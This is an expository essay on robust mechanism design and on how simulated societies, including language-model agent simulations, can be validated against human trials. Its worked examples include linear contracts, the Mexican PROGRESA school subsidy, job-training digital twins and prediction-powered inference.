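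Economists working on robust mechanism design look for rules that work without precise assumptions about the participants. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who began publishing on this in 2005, asked which goals a planner can achieve whatever people believe about one another. One example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If you value a painting at 100, bidding 100 is best whatever the others do. A lower bid could lose you the painting when you could have bought it for less than 100, and a higher bid could make you pay more than 100 for it. A planner who uses this auction doesn't need to simulate what bidders expect of one another.

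Gabriel Carroll's 2015 paper on linear contracts deals with actions that the planner doesn't know about. Suppose an employer knows that a worker can produce 100 at a personal cost of 25. If the simulated worker can only do this or nothing, the best contract is a bonus of just over 25 for producing 100. With a bonus of 26, the employer keeps 74. But suppose the real worker also knows a shortcut that costs nothing and produces 100 with a probability of 5%, and nothing otherwise. The shortcut earns the worker 1.3 on average, compared with 26 − 25 = 1 for honest work, so the worker takes it and the employer keeps an average of 5 − 1.3 = 3.7.

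If the employer instead pays the worker half of whatever they produce, honest work earns the worker 50 − 25 = 25, and the shortcut earns only 2.5. The worker will switch to an unknown action only if it earns them more than 25 after its cost, which means that it must produce more than 50. The employer therefore keeps at least 25, whatever other actions the worker has. More generally, if the known action produces $y$ at a cost of $c$ and the worker receives a share $a$, the employer keeps at least

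$$(1-a)\left(y - \frac{c}{a}\right)$$

This is highest at $a = \sqrt{c/y}$, which is one half here. Carroll proved that no other form of contract can give the employer a better guarantee.

The guarantee reduces what the employer keeps from 74 to 50 if the worker has no shortcut. It also holds only if workers choose whatever pays them most after costs. People who reject offers they consider unfair, as many do in the ultimatum game, might refuse a contract that gives half of their output to someone else.

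## How can a simulated society be validated before its advice is used?

Only a few kinds of institution have a guarantee like the one for linear contracts. For most rules, a planner must rely on a forecast and needs evidence that it holds for people. The table lists the usual tests, starting with those that a simulation with the wrong agents can pass most easily.

| Test | What passing it rules out | What may still be wrong |
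|---|---|---|
| Checking the code | Bugs and misread descriptions | Everything about people |
| Plausibility to experts | Glaring omissions | Anything the experts have never seen |
| Reproducing a known broad pattern | Agents that react in plainly the wrong direction | The mechanism behind the pattern |
| Matching several patterns at once | Many rival mechanisms | Mechanisms that agree on all those patterns |
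| Matching individual differences and decision rules | Correct totals produced by the wrong behaviour | Behaviour under other conditions |
| Predicting held-out outcomes | Fitting to the quirks of one data set | The response to a change of rules |
| Predicting held-out interventions | Wrong responses to changes like those tested | Responses to a different kind of rule |

### From working code to matching people

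An easy way to check the code is to run a case with a known answer. In a public goods game with equal sharing, self-interested agents should learn to give nothing. If they settle on giving 3 coins, the program has a bug or the training stopped too soon. Rebuilding a model from its written description catches more errors, as it did with Axelrod's metanorms model, but neither check tests whether the agents behave like people.

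Experts can spot what a simulation leaves out, such as the people who need an exit with a ramp in the stadium model. Their approval means less when the agents are language models, because these models write plausible text regardless of how they would behave under a new rule. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* points out that many different decision rules can produce equally plausible text. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026), a review of how researchers validate such simulations, describes studies that count readers' inability to tell the agents' answers from human ones as evidence of validity, but reading one conversation doesn't show how a thousand agents would react to a tax.

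Reproducing known results is a better test, but it can mislead unless those results include changes that had no effect on people. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments in which language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. The models also found significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none. Suppose a simulation has both of these rates, and 30 of 100 candidate rules really work. It would approve about 24 of the 30 rules that work and 58 of the 70 that don't. Only 29% of the approved rules would work, so a planner would do as well by picking one of the 100 at random.

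Matching several patterns at once can separate mechanisms that a single pattern can't. Ecologists who build agent-based models call this pattern-oriented modelling. In the earlier example of falling contributions, nobody could tell whether players were giving one coin less than the group's last average or one coin less than they each gave last time. If four players start at 10, 10, 4 and 4, the first rule has all four give 6 in the next round, while the second has them give 9, 9, 3 and 3. The average is 6 either way, but the spread between players differs. A researcher who checks both the average and the spread can reject one of the rules, and with it the wrong advice about hiring a player who always gives 10. The method works only if the patterns are different enough. Checking the total in the pot as well as the average contribution, for example, wouldn't help, because the total is just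 the average multiplied by the number of players.

Some simulations match group totals even though their agents' individual decisions are wrong, as in the networked Prisoner's Dilemma, so researchers also compare individuals. How close the match has to be depends on the claim. According to Wu and colleagues, a simulation needs less variety among its agents to show where a group settles than to show how it gets there. But even a good match with individuals is not enough for policy advice. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes an earlier set of digital twins, built from the answers of more than 2,000 people. The twins predicted those people's other answers with 72% accuracy, only slightly below the consistency of the people's own repeated answers. Yet they reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in the same people.

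### Held-out outcomes, and whether they were really held out

Researchers test a simulation's predictions by building it on part of their data and checking how well it predicts the rest. This catches a simulation that has merely memorised its data, but it doesn't show that the simulation has the right mechanism. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, cite an experiment in which a model trained on records of New York taxi rides predicted the next turn with high accuracy. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by its predictions, it looked nothing like Manhattan. Such a model may work well on an ordinary day but be useless for deciding which street to close.

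With language models, researchers also have to check whether the outcome was in the training data. Ludwig and colleagues propose giving the model the first half of a text and seeing whether it can complete the rest word for word. They tried this on descriptions of 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress, and GPT-4o completed 344 of them exactly. When told to ignore anything after the bill's date, it still completed 330. An exact completion is strong evidence that the model has seen the text, but the test can miss texts that the model learned from without memorising.

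GPT-4o also predicted from the descriptions whether each bill would pass, and was right 91.2% of the time for the House and 92.5% for the Senate. Always predicting failure would have been more accurate, at 92.6% and 94.0%, because only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% the Senate. A held-out test needs a simple forecast like this for comparison.

Results from after a model's training, like those Vivalt used, avoid the problem. Ludwig and colleagues also suggest using documents that were never public, or a random sample from a complete, well-defined collection. Random sampling works even if the model has memorised some cases, because it is as likely to have memorised the untested cases as the tested ones. For instance, a researcher could list 200 games that combine different group sizes, multipliers and sharing rules, and run a random 40 with people. The average error on the 40 is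 a fair estimate of the average error on the other 160, but not of the error on games outside the list.

In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) measured how well predictors work in a new setting. They gathered 44 data sets in which people stated the sure sum they considered as good as a lottery, such as $40 instead of a 50% chance of $100. They compared two economic models of risk-taking with two flexible machine-learning methods, which economists often call black boxes. When they trained and tested the methods on the same group of people, the black boxes were slightly more accurate in most groups.

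The black boxes could do much worse on a new group. Andrews and colleagues divided each method's error by the lowest error any of the methods could achieve when fitted directly to the new group. This ratio ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory, an economic model in which people overweight small chances and feel losses more than gains. It ran from 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Each range should contain the ratio for a new group at least 81% of the time.

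The change of people caused little of this difference. When Andrews and colleagues compared only groups who had faced the same lotteries, all the methods transferred about equally well. The black boxes fell behind when the lotteries were new. If this holds for simulated societies, a behavioural clone can probably move to new players more safely than to a new rule. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes a similar result from a 2019 study of cash payments to families who meet certain conditions. Structural models, which work out people's choices from what they want and what limits them, gave better recommendations for new places than black boxes did.

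### A school subsidy in Mexico

The classic test on a held-out intervention used a structural model of Mexican families. In 1997 Mexico began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural parents if their children attended school regularly. The payments were about a quarter of the average family's income. To evaluate the programme, the government randomly assigned 506 villages either to receive the payments from 1998 or to serve as controls.

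Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, built a model in which a couple decides each year whether to have another child and which of their children will go to school, work or stay at home. They fitted it only to families who had never received a subsidy, using data from the control villages and from the other villages before the payments began. Then they used the model to predict the subsidy's effects.

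They could do this because children's wages varied from family to family. Suppose the parents earn $Y$, a child could earn $w$, and the subsidy is $s$. The family has $Y+s$ if the child goes to school and $Y+w$ if the child works. An unsubsidised family with parental income $Y+s$ and a child's wage of $w-s$ would face the same two amounts. For example, parents who earn 1,000 pesos, with a child who could earn 300 and a subsidy of 100, choose between 1,100 with school and 1,300 with work. So do unsubsidised parents who earn 1,100 and whose child could earn 200. They could therefore use the unsubsidised families already in the data to predict the effect of a subsidy that no family had received.

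The argument assumes that parents treat a peso of subsidy like a peso of other income. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago built a rival model in which parents could treat the subsidy differently from a child's wages, but they needed data from after the payments began to estimate the difference.

For children aged 12 to 15 in the subsidised villages, the predicted attendance rates were within 1 percentage point of the actual rates, which were about three quarters for both girls and boys. The model predicted that the subsidy would raise girls' attendance by 10.1 points, and the experiment's estimates ranged from 7.9 to 10.3, depending on the method of comparison. The model predicted about the same effect for boys, but the experiment's estimates for boys were smaller and mostly not statistically different from zero.

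The model tended to underestimate attendance by a few percentage points where there was no subsidy, so it could predict boys' attendance under the subsidy almost correctly and still be wrong about the subsidy's effect on them. A planner who checked only the attendance rate under the new policy would have missed the error. The model also overestimated attendance by 7 to 8 points among children who had finished primary school but fallen behind, though these groups were small. Wolpin and Todd (2006) later published the study in the *American Economic Review* as *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*.

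This is stronger evidence than any test in an online game, because the families were in a real government programme with a lot of money at stake. But each family in the model decides on its own, and children's wages don't rise when many children leave work for school, so the model is not a society of interacting agents. A model can pass this test without getting the effects of interaction right.

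Todd and Wolpin then simulated subsidies that nobody had tried. Paying only for sixth grade and above, at 1.43 times the original rates, would cost the same as the original programme and increase the gain in schooling by about 25%. A bonus of 30,000 pesos for finishing ninth grade would cost about 50% more than the original programme and add less schooling. The experiment supports the first forecast better than the second, because higher payments for fewer grades are a modest change to the subsidy that the villages received. A bonus works only if parents plan years ahead, and comparing attendance one year into the programme hardly tests whether they do.

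Employers' rule changes can also serve as tests. In 1982 a firm offered a bonus to workers over 55 who retired. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1992) fitted several models to data from before the offer. A model in which workers plan ahead forecast the retirements better than a purely statistical one.

### Learning the size of the error from past trials

One successful forecast doesn't show how wrong the next might be, but a series of them can. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers have tested a number of rule changes both in a simulation and on people. On average the human effect was half the simulated one, and the results scattered around that half with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The simulation now forecasts that a new rule will raise cooperation by 10 points. The best estimate for people is 5 points, with a 95% range of

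$$0.5 \times 10 \pm 1.96 \times 3$$

or roughly −1 to 11. The rule has about a 95% chance of doing some good. If it has to gain 4 points to be worth its cost, the chance that it will is only 63%.

Choosing between two good rules is even harder. If a rival rule gains 8 points in the simulation, its estimated gain for people is 4 points. If the two errors are unrelated, the 1-point difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of $3\sqrt{2}$, or about 4.2 points. The rule that won in the simulation then has only a 59% probability of being better for people.

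This range still treats the half and the 3 points as known exactly. If they were estimated from ten past tests with simulated gains of about 10 points each, the range for the new rule widens to about −2 to 12. The past tests should also be of rules that the planner picked in the same way as the new one. If they were ordinary rules and the new one won a search through thousands, the search may have found a flaw in the simulation that the past tests didn't expose.

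Some of the scatter comes from sampling error in the human trials. If the gaps between the halved forecasts and the trial results have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the trials' sampling error has a standard deviation of 4, the simulation's own error is $\sqrt{5^2-4^2} = 3$ points. Ignoring the trials' sampling error would make the simulation look less accurate than it is.

*Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to job training in the United States. Each "digital twin" is a statistical prediction of what a person who took a training course would have earned without it. The twins are not agents, since they make no decisions and don't interact with anyone.

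To make these predictions, the researchers used tax records covering 327 million adults. They trained a machine-learning model to predict earnings from work history, industry, demographics and neighbourhood, using data on people who had not taken the courses. Another model estimated how likely each person was to enrol. Combining the two made the results less sensitive to mistakes in either. The estimated effect of a course is the difference between what its participants earned and what the models predict they would have earned without it.

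Such estimates may be biased, because people who sign up for training may be more motivated than others with the same record. Chetty and colleagues accept this and measure the bias. They compared their estimates with the results of 37 randomised trials, run between 2000 and 2019 on 24 programmes, to learn how large the bias tends to be and how much it varies. The typical error was about as large as that of the trials themselves, and 60% smaller than with the simpler statistical methods of earlier work. They then estimated the effects of training at sites and in years without a trial, using the 37 comparisons to judge how uncertain each estimate was. (Chetty also leads an organisation that invests in training programmes using these methods.)

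A simulation with agents could copy this approach, but it would need several things:

- **Dozens of rule changes with trustworthy results from people.** They should include changes that failed or had no effect, and long-term as well as short-term outcomes.
- **Forecasts that researchers fix before the results are known.** For past trials, they would need a language model published before the results.
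- **One unchanging procedure.** A record of errors belongs to a particular model, prompt and set of personas, and replacing the language model with a newer one means starting the record again, or at least rechecking it.
- **Past rules that resemble the new one.** Errors on sharing rules tell a planner little about errors on tax schedules.

This is affordable for short online games. Balaguer and colleagues' seven-cycle experiment on sharing a pot cost about $24 per person. At that price, 37 trials, each testing two rules with 50 groups of four per rule, would need 14,800 people and cost about $360,000. But the resulting record would apply to such games, not to towns or tax systems.

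An agent simulation also has a harder task than Chetty and colleagues had. They could see what people earned after the training, and had to predict only what they would have earned without it. A society of agents that recommends an untried rule must also predict how people would behave under that rule. The closest thing to such a record so far comes from Vivalt, who tested language models' direct forecasts on hundreds of questions without simulating a society.

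### Adding a few people to many simulated ones

If a planner can run a small trial of the new rule, simulated participants can make the trial's results more precise. Ludwig and colleagues argue that simulated participants can amplify a small human sample but can't replace it.

Replacing people with a simulation is risky even when the simulation is accurate on average. Suppose simulated players give half a coin too much under a new rule and half a coin too little under the old one. Their average error is zero, but they overstate the effect of the change by one coin. If the true effect is one coin, the simulated effect is two. Hullman and colleagues cite a related experiment in which a model's labels for a set of texts were 90% accurate, yet an analysis that used them was off by about 30%. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

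Several methods correct for such errors, and one of the best known is prediction-powered inference. The researcher first has $n$ people play under the rule and simulates the same people. Then the researcher simulates a much larger number, $N$, of others from the same population. If $Y_i$ is what person $i$ did and $f(X)$ is what the simulation predicts for a person with characteristics $X$, the estimate of the human average is

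$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[Y_i - f(X_i)\right]$$

The estimate starts with the simulated average and corrects it by the average gap between real people and their simulated versions. Suppose that 100 people give 5 coins on average, while the simulation predicts 7 for the same 100 people and 7.2 for 10,000 others. The simulation is 2 coins too high for the 100 people, so the estimate is 7.2 − 2 = 5.2 coins. If the simulation is off by the same amount for everyone, this correction removes the error, however large it is. To estimate the effect of a new rule, the researcher makes this estimate under both the new rule and the old one and takes the difference.

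How much the simulated people help depends on how well the simulation tracks differences between individuals. If the researcher gives the simulation the best possible weight and simulates a very large number of people, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between what people do and what the simulation predicts for them. With a correlation of 0.9, 100 real people give as precise an estimate as 526 would without the simulation. With 0.7, they match 196, and with about 0.2, the correlation for the twins in Peng and colleagues' studies, they match only 104. Making the simulation's average more accurate doesn't help, because the method already corrects the average. Hullman and colleagues warn that the gains may be modest when human behaviour varies a lot.

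The method still requires a trial in which a random sample of the people the planner cares about face the new rule, though it makes that trial cheaper. People in an institution also affect one another, so each group counts as one independent observation, and a hundred people in groups of four supply only 25 observations.

### If validation needs people, why simulate?

If a planner needs human trials before trusting a simulation, and has only one rule to evaluate that is cheap to test, such as a new way of dividing the pot in an online game, the planner might as well test the rule on people and skip the simulation.

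It is weaker when there are many rules and few of them can have a trial. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 5,000 job training programmes in the United States have had a randomised trial, according to Chetty and colleagues, and the rest probably never will. If 37 trials are enough to learn how large the method's errors are, it can give usable estimates for many programmes that will never have a trial. Similarly, a few dozen trials of sharing rules could show how far to trust a simulation's forecasts for hundreds of untested rules.

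Andrews and colleagues make clear that this reply depends on the new rule change coming from the same population as the past ones. Suppose it does, and a simulation has already forecast nine past changes. If the ten forecast errors are ranked by size, the new one is equally likely to take any place. It has a 2 in 10 chance of being the largest or the smallest, so it falls within the range of the past nine 80% of the time, whether or not the errors follow a bell curve. Reaching 95% requires 39 past changes.

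A simulation's track record should be measured by rule changes, however many people its data cover. A simulation fitted to data on ten million taxpayers who all lived under one tax law has no record of predicting the effects of a rule change. Andrews and colleagues note that data from before and after a new policy are unlikely to come from the same population. Their method still works if the researcher has several past cases, each with a forecast made before the change and the outcome after it.

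They also calculate how the guarantee weakens if the new case comes from a different population, in which any kind of case may be up to $\Gamma$ times more or less common than among the past cases. With 44 past cases, the 81% guarantee in the lottery study would fall to 70% for $\Gamma = 2$, 54% for $\Gamma = 3$, and 18% for $\Gamma = 5$. If the new rule is of a kind that could not have occurred among the past cases, no value of $\Gamma$ is large enough and there is no guarantee.

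The reply therefore fails for rules unlike any tried before, which are also the rules people most want to simulate. If a simulation has been tested on forty small changes to a sharing formula, we can't use its errors on those changes to estimate how wrong it will be about a rule that lets members expel one another. It may still predict the effects of that rule well.

Todd and Wolpin got around this for the school subsidy by showing that it was equivalent to a difference that already existed between families. A planner with a new rule should look for a similar equivalent. A tax on income from a second job, for instance, changes what the job pays, and people already hold second jobs at many rates of pay. Expulsion has no such equivalent in the records of a game in which nobody could be expelled, so the planner would have to try it on a small group first. A short trial would still miss slow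 responses, such as that of Danish earnings to taxes.
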